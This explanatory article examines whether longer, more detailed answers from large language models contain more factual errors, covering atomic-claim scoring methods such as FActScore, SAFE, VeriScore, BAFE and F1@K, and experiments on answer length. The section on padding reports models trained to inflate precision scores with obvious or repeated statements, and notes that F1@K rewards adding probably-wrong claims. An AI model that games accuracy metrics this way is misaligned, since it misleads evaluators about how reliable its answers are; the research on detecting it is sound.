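# Detail and unnoticed factual errors in AI answers

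## What counts as detail, and how can adding it add errors?

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on a very large body of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. The same model can answer a question in one vague sentence or in several pages of names, dates, figures and citations, and some of those details may be wrong. A false detail is a wrong name, date, number, place, quotation or citation in an otherwise reasonable answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives an example from February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Such pictures had existed for nearly two decades, and Google's parent company Alphabet then lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Bard's sentence would have been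 true if it had said only that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when and where the botanist Ilse Marwede was born. Marwede is invented, and so are these three answers:

- She was born in Germany in the late nineteenth century.
- She was born in Leipzig on 14 March 1871.
- She was born in Leipzig on 14 March 1871, the second child of a bookbinder, and her family moved to Dresden when she was six.

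The first answer makes two claims, one about the place and one about the time. The second also makes two. The third repeats those and adds that she was a second child, that her parent bound books, and that the family moved to Dresden when she was six. The move counts as one claim, or two if her age is counted separately.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Researchers call these units atomic claims or atomic facts. Each is a short statement containing one piece of information, which a checker can judge true or false separately. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used them to test model-written biographies because sentences were too coarse. Sentences from ChatGPT at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information.

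*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) sets four conditions for an atomic claim. It cannot be split into simpler claims without losing meaning. It must also keep enough of the original wording to avoid ambiguity, state something worth checking (not an opinion or a commonplace), and make sense without the surrounding text. "She was six at the time" fails the last condition because it doesn't name the person or the event.

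The idea of an atomic fact comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom each such fact gave a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applies this literally, splitting sentences until every claim holds one property of one thing or one relation between two. But as *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out, recent research on language seldom defines atomic facts rigorously, and different splitting methods yield averages of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. One of its examples is a sentence about an athlete who was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. This can be treated as one claim, or as three about the medal, the venue and the date. If only the date is wrong, the error rate is one in one under the first approach and one in three under the second. Error rates are therefore comparable only when the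 same method was used to split the claims.

### More claims, or finer ones

The two ways to add detail are to make existing claims more specific and to add new claims. The second answer about Marwede makes both of the first answer's claims more specific. The third keeps the second answer's claims unchanged and adds new ones.

Granularity is how fine or coarse a claim is. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the skateboarder Tony Hawk. A writer can give his birthplace as San Diego, as California or as the United States, and can refer to him as Tony Hawk, a skateboarder or a sportsman. The other kind of detail adds information without making the existing claim finer. In the paper's example, a sentence says that a skateboarder wins a competition. Mentioning a new record as well tells the reader more, but doesn't identify the skateboarder or the competition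 any more precisely.

Length is only a rough guide to either. The second answer about Marwede is much finer than the first but one word shorter. Ellinger and colleagues tried using word count to rank correct answers from fine to coarse. It ordered 50.49% of pairs correctly across their whole test set and 51.54% among versions of the same answer, both close to chance. But those answers were mostly short phrases. In full sentences, length correlated with human ratings of how specific a sentence is, from 0.45 for tweets to 0.68 for Yelp reviews.

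A follow-up by Ellinger and Groh (2026), *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, found even more support for word count as a measure of detail. On 162 pairs of answers that human annotators could put in order, word count matched their judgements better than the purpose-built granularity score did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.38 for word count, 0.26 for the score and 0.48 for a combination of the two. Ellinger and Groh still warn that longer answers are "not necessarily finer-grained".

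Answers of similar length can also contain different numbers of claims. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, ChatGPT averaged 154.5 words and 34.7 claims, while the search-based system PerplexityAI averaged 151.0 words and 40.8 claims. An experiment that varies only the length of answers doesn't establish how much the number of claims or their granularity changed with it.

What the two kinds of detail have in common is informativeness, meaning how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. Goren and colleagues measure it by asking how many things of the same type fit a claim:

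I(claim) = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number in all)

At the time of the query, the public database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London. "Born in England" therefore scores about 0.28 and "born in London" about 0.39, while "is a person" is true of everyone listed and scores zero. The information in a whole answer is the sum of the scores of its distinct claims, so adding a new claim and making an existing one more specific are measured on the same scale.

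Ellinger and Groh do something similar for dates. They count a thousand-year span as no information and a single day as full information, so a correct century is worth about 0.18 and a correct year about 0.54. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) uses a more arbitrary scale. A correct answer at any level of detail counts as accurate, but only the finest level scores 1 for informativeness, and each coarser level scores less at a rate the experimenter picks. The first two measures also make a simplifying assumption, that every person, day or city is equally likely.

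### Why a finer claim is never more probable

Probability theory puts a price on both kinds of detail. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

because the second factor cannot exceed 1. This is the conjunction rule. Every case in which both statements hold is also a case in which A holds, so the pair can never be more probable than A alone, although people often judge it to be.

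The rule applies when an answer gains claims, and also when a claim becomes more specific, because the specific claim implies the general one. "Born in Leipzig" means "born in Germany, and in Leipzig in particular". If a model's evidence makes Germany 90% probable, and Leipzig 60% probable given Germany, then Leipzig is 54% probable. The specific claim is as probable as the general one only when the extra detail is certain given the general one.

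Ellinger and Groh give the example of Albert Einstein's birth date. If a model were asked for it several times and gave different days and months but always the year 1879, the year alone would be a safer answer than any of the full dates. They also measured the effect on Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, using questions about when well-known people were born and died. The model's original answers were correct 38.36% of the time. When the researchers shortened every more specific date to the year, 74.53% were correct. That gap somewhat overstates the model's mistakes, because the test counted an exact date as wrong wherever the reference gave only a year or a century.

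The rule only compares a claim with a less detailed version of the same claim, given the same evidence. It does not rank unrelated claims. A model may well have better grounds for Einstein's exact birthday than for the century in which an obscure botanist was born. A model that looks up a date in an archive also has new evidence, which can make the full date more probable than the year alone was before.

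### The number of false claims and their share

Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that the evidence supports. Min and colleagues compute it for each answer, then average over the answers a model gives. "Precision" has its statistical sense here, so a vague answer scores perfectly if all its claims are supported, and a wrong date lowers the score however exact it is. As they acknowledge, the score does not measure coverage, the share of the wanted information that an answer contains. A model that writes two safe sentences can therefore score higher than one that writes a full biography.

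An invented example shows what this share leaves out. A short answer makes 20 claims with a factual precision of 95%, and a longer answer keeps those 20 and adds 60 more. The table gives three possible results for the longer answer. Its fourth column assumes that errors are independent, so one false claim doesn't make another more likely.

| Claims | Factual precision | False claims, on average | Chance that every claim is true | Error rate among the 60 added claims |
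|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 1 | about 36% | – |
| 80 | 97% | 2.4 | about 9% | about 2.3% |
| 80 | 95% | 4 | about 1.7% | 5% |
| 80 | 90% | 8 | about 0.02% | about 11.7% |

In the bottom row, precision drops only from 95% to 90%, but the number of false claims rises from one to eight. The chance that an answer has no errors falls from about 36% (0.95 to the 20th power) to about 0.02% (0.9 to the 80th).

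The last column is the marginal error rate, the share of false claims among those the longer answer adds. In the bottom row, 8 − 1 = 7 of the 60 added claims are false, or about 11.7%. This is higher than the long answer's overall error rate of 10%, because that rate also includes the 20 safer claims.

When an answer adds claims, the share of false claims rises if the marginal error rate is above the short answer's error rate, here 5%, and falls if it is below. The number of false claims rises in either case, unless every added claim is true. In the second row of the table, the longer answer has better factual precision but more than twice as many false claims. Refining claims keeps their number the same and makes each one less probable or, at best, equally probable, so on the same evidence the expected number of false claims and their share either both rise or both stay the same.

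Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once. If the 80 claims in the bottom row were either all true or all false, the chance of a faultless answer would be 90% instead of 0.02%. The average would still be eight false claims, because it is the sum of each claim's chance of being false, whether or not the errors occur together. The average is therefore the more robust of the two figures.

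Published results also show that one model can make more false claims than another even when the same share of its claims is false. Min and colleagues estimated that about 40% of the claims made by each of two open models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, were true. Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so roughly 10 of Alpaca's claims were false, compared with 27 of Vicuna's. Vicuna also made more than twice as many true claims.

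More recent commercial models show the same pattern at much lower error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, reports tests of GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer. OpenAI had seen something similar with an earlier model, o3, which made more claims overall than its predecessor, o1, and so made both more accurate claims and more false ones.

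OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart released with GPT-5 in 2025, shows these measures together. The share of claims that were false was nearly the same for o3 (12.7%) and the older GPT-4o (12.9%). But o3 made slightly more correct claims per answer (7.7 against 6.8), and a slightly larger share of its answers contained a major false claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The reasoning version of GPT-5 is a counterexample, since it also made more correct claims per answer than GPT-4o (7.2), but only 4.5% of its claims were false and only 4.8% of its answers contained a major false claim.

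So better models can say more with fewer errors, and they have kept improving. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's ChatGPT update, reports both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of answers with at least one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. But comparing models cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the newer model may also know more or search better. To isolate it, researchers need to have the same model answer the same questions both briefly and at length.

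Whether detail makes answers less accurate is then three questions: whether the number of false claims rises, whether their share rises, and whether anyone notices them. The third matters because few readers check everything. In the invented example, a reader who picks five of the 80 claims at random and checks them perfectly has a 58% chance of finding none of the eight false ones.

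## How do researchers count the false claims in an answer?

Most methods for counting false claims follow the same steps. A program splits an answer into atomic claims, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Suppose a chatbot writes this about Ilse Marwede, the invented botanist:

> Ilse Marwede was a German botanist, born in Leipzig in 1871. She studied the mosses of the Harz mountains and published a guide to them in 1904. It won a medal.

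Splitting this text gives eight claims. The program rewrites any that don't make sense alone, such as "It won a medal". It then retrieves evidence, in this case an encyclopedia article (invented, like Marwede). A language model compares each claim with the article and gives the claim a label.

| Claim | What the article says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Marwede was a botanist | The same | Supported |
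| Marwede was German | The same | Supported |
| Marwede was born in Leipzig | The same | Supported |
| Marwede was born in 1871 | The same | Supported |
| Marwede studied the mosses of the Harz | The same | Supported |
| Marwede published a guide to the mosses of the Harz | The same | Supported |
| Marwede's guide to the mosses of the Harz appeared in 1904 | It appeared in 1907 | Not supported |
| Marwede's guide to the mosses of the Harz won a medal | Nothing | Not supported |

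The article supports six of the eight claims, so the answer's factual precision is 75%. That figure depends on how finely the program splits the answer and where it looks for evidence. If it had also searched the web and found a mention of the medal in an old newspaper, the score would be seven of eight, or 87.5%.

### From one Wikipedia page to a web search

Min and colleagues established this procedure in 2023 with FActScore. At first, one group of people corrected lists of claims that a model had generated, and a second group compared each claim with Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The researchers then automated the work with a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to label each claim true or false. Its best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores.

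That closeness is partly due to errors cancelling out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so it often scored answers too high. The smaller model, combined with a second statistical check, made mistakes in both directions and often came closer to the correct total. A method can therefore estimate a model's average accurately while mislabeling many individual claims.

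FActScore checks whether a chosen source supports each claim, so a true claim fails if that source omits it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia's page on the film confirms this, but its page on Flaherty doesn't, so FActScore counts the claim as unsupported.

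Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, checked claims against Google Search results instead of a single page. Their method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), rewrites each claim, drops those irrelevant to the question, and runs several searches before labeling each remaining claim. To test models on more than biographies, they had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of thousands of questions on 38 topics.

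SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If that sample is typical, the workers mislabelled about a fifth of all the claims (76% of the disputed 28%), so human labels are an imperfect benchmark. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it can't be used to estimate how often SAFE and the workers made the same mistake. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the workers.

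In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected to what SAFE counts as a claim. They found that SAFE tried to verify a comparison between a plant pigment and a superhero's cape. It also split a remark about one museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." VeriScore extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, and keeps each event together with its time and place. It reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Three annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

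Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which combines the two kinds of evidence, to study how length affects accuracy. BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. It then rewrites only the claims that fail this check and runs one Google search for each. To compare methods, the researchers had three annotators with full internet access label 786 claims from biographies, and treated the majority label as correct.

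| Method | Agreement with human labels | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE searched more than BAFE but was not more accurate. For example, both checked the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which didn't give the number, and SAFE got the claim wrong. BAFE's single search found a Wikipedia snippet with the number.

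BAFE's own designers ran the comparison, which leaves out VeriScore and includes only biographies, a subject Wikipedia covers well. Even BAFE's verdicts differed from the annotators' on about one claim in nine, more than twice the 4.5% of claims that OpenAI counted as false in answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5. With checkers this imperfect, a small difference between two models means little unless the checker makes similar mistakes on both.

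### What researchers use in 2026

All four methods are at least a year old, but researchers still usually follow the same procedure. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most research on the accuracy of long answers splits them into claims, searches for evidence and verifies each claim. VeriScore is still in regular use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare five ways of training models to be more accurate.

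Other researchers have adapted the procedure. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore, and *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) provides separate checkers for nine kinds of task, including programming and scientific references. Splitting an answer into separate claims also seems to make a checker more sensitive to errors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct answers for *Can We Trust the Judges?* and found that measures based on separate claims reflected the extent of the errors better than language models that graded the answer as a whole.

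### How F1@K rewards detail

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that factual precision ignores coverage, so an answer can get a perfect score with a single safe fact. Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims, so researchers must decide how to handle it. One model that Amatya and colleagues trained often gave one-word answers to general questions. Its precision was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero, and 78.1% when the researchers left them out.

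Wei and colleagues therefore proposed F1@K, which combines precision with a rough measure of coverage. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision P = S / T

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

and the score is zero if S is zero. This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.

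Take two answers from the earlier invented example: a short one with 19 of its 20 claims supported (95%), and a long one with 72 of its 80 (90%). With K = 40, the short answer's recall is 19/40, or 0.475, and its F1@K is 2 × 0.95 × 0.475 / 1.425 = 0.633. The long answer has more than 40 supported claims, so its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 2 × 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.947. Other values of K give other results:

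| K | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.974 | 0.947 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| 40 | 0.633 | 0.947 |
| 80 | 0.380 | 0.900 |

The short answer scores higher at K = 10, the two score almost the same at K = 20, and the long answer scores much higher at K = 40.

As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. With K = 40, the short answer scores 0.633, so it would gain from any extra claim with more than about a 32% chance of being supported, including many that are probably wrong. Once an answer has K supported claims, its recall cannot rise further, and an extra claim helps only if it is roughly as likely to be supported as the claims already there.

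Wei and colleagues describe K as the answer length that a user prefers, but researchers often derive it from the models they are testing. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the tested models for each type of question, which was 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact and 11 for prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A model's score then depends partly on how much the other models wrote. When Amatya and colleagues raised K from 5 to 29 for the same set of biographies, written by the open model Llama 3.1 8B, F1@K fell from 0.442 to 0.331.

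Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 out of 100. A later version wrote about nine sentences per answer and averaged 43.5. They attribute the lower score to its shorter answers.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the number of facts a good answer needs cannot be inferred from how models behave, because it depends on the question and on how much detail the user asked for. They instead extract a list of facts from documents about the question, have a language model rate the importance of each fact, and score the answer by how many of them it covers. Extra claims do not raise the score unless they match a fact on the list. The score is therefore only as reliable as the documents and the model's ratings.

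### Unsupported claims and false ones

In the Marwede example, the article contradicts the date of the guide but doesn't mention the medal, which she may well have won. Most scores treat the two claims alike. BAFE, for instance, counts any claim that fails both of its checks as a factual error.

Counting every unsupported claim as false, rather than only the contradicted ones, can greatly increase the total. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The annotators found support for 176 claims (55%) and a contradiction for only nine (2.8%). The search results didn't settle the other 135. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers. Song and colleagues then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one label because contradictions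 were so rare.

The share of unsupported claims that the source contradicts varies with the subject and the source. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI and found that a specific sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Most of the others were missing from the page, subjective, or mislabelled by the annotators.

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore's labels by having two team members independently judge 300 claims without seeing the labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore's labels were correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If VeriScore accepts 70 out of 100 claims, then at those rates about 78 are actually supported, so the true share of unsupported claims is about 22%, not 30%.

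The choice of source matters even more. When the researchers rechecked the same biographies using only each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length. An error rate from one of these methods is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which source the checker used, and error rates from two papers are rarely comparable.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* avoids the problem by testing models on pit stops in motor races, a closed subject for which the researchers have complete data. They can then report claims the data contradict separately from claims the data cannot settle. No such complete record exists for open questions.

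### Serious errors and minor ones

FActScore assumes that every claim matters equally, and SAFE, VeriScore and BAFE also count each claim once. If an answer about a medicine makes 20 claims and one is wrong, it scores 95% whether the mistake is the dose or the middle name of the chemist who discovered the medicine.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model falsify the most important piece of information in each, for example by calling the Apache leader Geronimo a Sioux. FActScore fell by only about 5–7%. The drop was small because the falsified information was a small part of each answer. Answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 claims on average, of which only about four were vital to the question.

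Some researchers have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important. They calculate precision for the vital claims alone and flag any answer with a false vital claim. This detects planted errors better, but the model can also mislabel claims.

Models with the same error rate can also make errors of different severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) used language models to rate the severity of errors, from small imprecisions to complete fabrications. Two open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, both had an error rate of 58.6%, but DeepSeek's error count fell more slowly as severity increased. The evidence is tentative because the ranking of models changed a great deal when Wang used a coarser severity scale.

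### Padding, repetition and vagueness

Precision also rises when an answer adds claims that are almost certainly true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer plays football, or to repeat the same safe facts in different words. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without a filter called Core.

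| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, writing normally | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has very little factual knowledge, but with this training its output easily outscored the normal biographies of a much better model.

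Core runs after an answer is split into claims and before those claims are checked. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the claim's probability given only things that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this is a person", so a surprising claim weighs more than an obvious one. Core then selects claims so that none follows from another and their total weight is as large as possible. For example, it keeps "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" and drops "Michael Collins was a pilot", which follows from it.

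Padding still affects scores in 2026. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the biographies from each model that wrote at length. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. Its answer scored 0.93 on the share of claims that were supported.

SAFE's relevance check is meant to catch such cases, but Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues left it out of their methods because it also removed claims that belonged in the count. When Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter to VeriScore, precision fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general questions. Among the removed claims on which the two human checkers agreed, the filter was right about only 55%, so the answers contain some padding, but less than those drops suggest.

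Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connections between them. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that a karate victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing that the victory strengthened the reputation. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* objects more broadly that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot represent the order or grouping of facts.

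Vagueness is harder to filter out than padding because a vague claim can be relevant and appear only once. "Marwede was a scientist who was born in Germany in the nineteenth century" scores 100%, while the more informative biography scores 75%. F1@K doesn't correct for this because it counts supported claims without measuring how specific they are. Core doesn't either, because it selects a specific claim over a vague one only when the answer contains both.

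VeriScore can make precise claims riskier than vague ones because it keeps times and places attached to claims. "Born in Leipzig on 14 March 1871" earns one point if every detail is right and nothing if the day is wrong, while "born in Germany" earns the same point with much less risk. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses this by scoring the core of a claim and its qualifiers separately. If an answer gives France's population correctly but attaches the wrong year, it loses credit only for the year.

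On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore, when both used the same large model. The improvement is modest, and TriQua still counts "in 1871" and "in the nineteenth century" as one qualifier each, so the more precise date gets no extra credit. Distinguishing them requires a measure of informativeness, which none of the four main methods includes.

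## Are longer answers less accurate?

In the most direct test, longer answers were less accurate, but only by a few percentage points. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write about the same subjects at five lengths. They measured factual precision with BAFE, their two-step check against Wikipedia and Google.

The subjects were 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and 140 other things, such as the Crab Nebula, the Boston Tea Party and the Hendra virus. Each prompt asked for around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The rest of the prompt stayed the same and asked for a comprehensive, detailed answer with only accurate information. For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

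Four points is a small drop, but the longer biographies contain many more claims. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many claims the biographies of each length contain, so any count of the false ones is an estimate. The table below assumes 25 claims per 100 words, slightly more than in the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected. Like BAFE, it counts every unsupported claim as false.

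| Length of biography | Factual precision | Claims (assumed) | False claims | Error rate among the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 25 | 1.4 | – |
| 200 words | 92.2% | 50 | 3.9 | 10.1% |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 125 | 11.9 | 10.6% |

On these assumptions, a 500-word biography contains more than eight times as many false claims as a 100-word one. The short biography has an error rate of 5.5%. The rate in the added text is nearly twice that, about 10%, and hardly changes between the second hundred words and the three hundred after that. So accuracy seems to drop after the first 100 words and then level off. The average accuracy of the whole answer still falls gradually as it gets longer, because more of it comes from the less accurate part.

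Calculating the error rate among the added claims requires only that claims increase in proportion to words; it doesn't depend on the figure of 25. If the 500-word biographies had three times as many claims as the 100-word ones, instead of five times, that error rate would be 11.5% instead of 10.5%. For the subjects other than people, the same calculation gives 3.4%, compared with 1.9% in the 100-word answers.

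Biographies that GPT-4o wrote at its default length show the same early drop. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. Those later sentences contained an average of 60.4 claims per biography, of which about 5.6 were unsupported.

A longer answer can also change the claims in a shorter one or make them more specific. Zhao and colleagues print all five of GPT-4o's biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word version dates his appointment as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to February 2010. The 200-word version dates it to 2009, which the researchers mark as wrong. For his earlier appointment to the Jammu and Kashmir High Court, the three shortest versions give only a year, 1997. The 400-word version gives 7 March 1994 and the 500-word version gives 7 July 2000, so the dates conflict. GPT-4o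 therefore made more specific claims as well as more claims in longer answers, and the experiment can't separate their effects on accuracy.

The longer versions also contain more praise, for example of Kakru's integrity and his efforts to make the courts efficient. This praise is hard to check. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 claims that their human annotators had disagreed on, and classed 26% as subjective and ambiguous. Another 35% depended on how strictly the annotator judged. BAFE assumes that every statement is verifiable, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the drop in precision may come from empty praise rather than false details.

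### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all on biographies.

One is error propagation. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what is already there, so one mistake could lead to others. To look for this, the researchers went through the claims in each answer in order, and marked each supported claim 0 and each unsupported claim 1. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to occur a fixed distance apart:

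r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t+k) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)²

Here x(t) is the mark of claim t, m is the average mark in that answer, and the upper sum runs over all pairs of claims that are k places apart. If r(k) is near zero, an error in one claim doesn't help predict an error k claims later.

The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1, so a claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was. For claims further apart, up to a distance of eight, the correlation was close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost the same result, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B showed a somewhat higher correlation between neighbouring claims (0.18).

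Because this measure compares each claim with the average of its own answer, it can't detect an answer that is entirely wrong, such as one that describes the wrong person. It shows that errors are mostly scattered within an answer, but not that all answers are equally prone to them.

The researchers also had a model introduce a small mistake into the first sentence of each biography, then had GPT-4o continue from the altered sentence. In one example, the model changed the actor Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

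| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

After an altered opening, the second sentence was only half a point less accurate, and the rest of the biography was slightly more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the altered opening led the model to leave out some details. One altered opening put the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o still placed his show in Cleveland, but it omitted his birth date, which it had got wrong in the original version.

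The planted mistakes were deliberately minor, and the model may well have been able to produce the correct facts. The model's own mistakes could do more damage, particularly if it has misidentified the person. But the experiment does show that small early slips don't cause the general decline.

The second possible cause is long context. A model might become less accurate as the text before the point where it is writing gets longer. To test this, the researchers asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first section covered either early life or personal life, and its length varied.

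The length of the earlier section made almost no difference to the precision of the career section. With early life first, precision was 92.50% after 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. With personal life first, it was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after 450. This is further evidence against error propagation, since a longer opening section gives the model more chances to make mistakes that could affect the next one. But a few hundred words is a short context by current standards, and the result may not hold for reports of many pages.

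The remaining explanation is facts exhaustion, which Zhao and colleagues favour. In a short answer, a model can use the facts it produces most reliably. As the answer gets longer, the model runs out of these and turns to facts it produces less reliably, or to guesses. If so, precision should depend on how much the model has to write about each topic, even when the total length is the same.

The researchers therefore compared 400-word biographies about one topic with biographies that spent 200 words on each of two topics. They combined the results so that each topic contributed the same number of words to both sides of the comparison. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% with one and 85.4% with two. For every pair of topics, precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the biography covered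 both.

Total length can't explain this difference, because the answers were the same length. When GPT-4o could choose what to include, even its 500-word biographies were more accurate (90.5%) than these 400-word ones, although the prompts also differed in other ways. Asking for 400 words about an obscure actor's childhood seems more likely to produce false claims than asking for a longer account of the actor's whole life.

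The evidence for facts exhaustion is still indirect. Zhao and colleagues could not observe which facts GPT-4o had learned well, so they inferred the cause from the pattern of errors. Writing 400 words about one topic may also lead a model to give more precise dates or add more empty praise. Exhaustion doesn't explain the 2009 date in Kakru's biography, because the model had already given a better date for the same event in the shorter version.

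It is also unclear how far the results generalise. The length experiments tested only GPT-4o, partly because they need a model that reliably follows instructions about length. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so each prompt has one answer. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, which could make uncertain details vary more between answers. GPT-4o was also writing from memory. A model that searches the web can find new facts as it writes, so exhaustion might set in much later, and Zhao and colleagues suggest retrieval as a remedy.

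The kind of task also affects accuracy, and by more than length does. Ravichander and colleagues found that up to 86% of a model's claims were false, depending on the kind of task, while the difference between a short biography and a long one was only four points.

### When brevity causes errors

Asking for a short answer can also make a model less accurate. The company Giskard found this with Phare, a multilingual benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate*. When Giskard added instructions such as "Answer briefly", many models became more likely to produce false information. In some cases, their resistance to hallucination fell by as much as 20 percent.

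Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false claim takes space. Suppose a user asks why Ilse Marwede, the invented botanist, turned down the Nobel Prize. A model limited to one sentence may make up a reason, while a model with a paragraph can explain that nobody offered her the prize and that there is no Nobel Prize for botany, then suggest which award the user may be thinking of. The longer answer replaces a false claim with several that the model can support.

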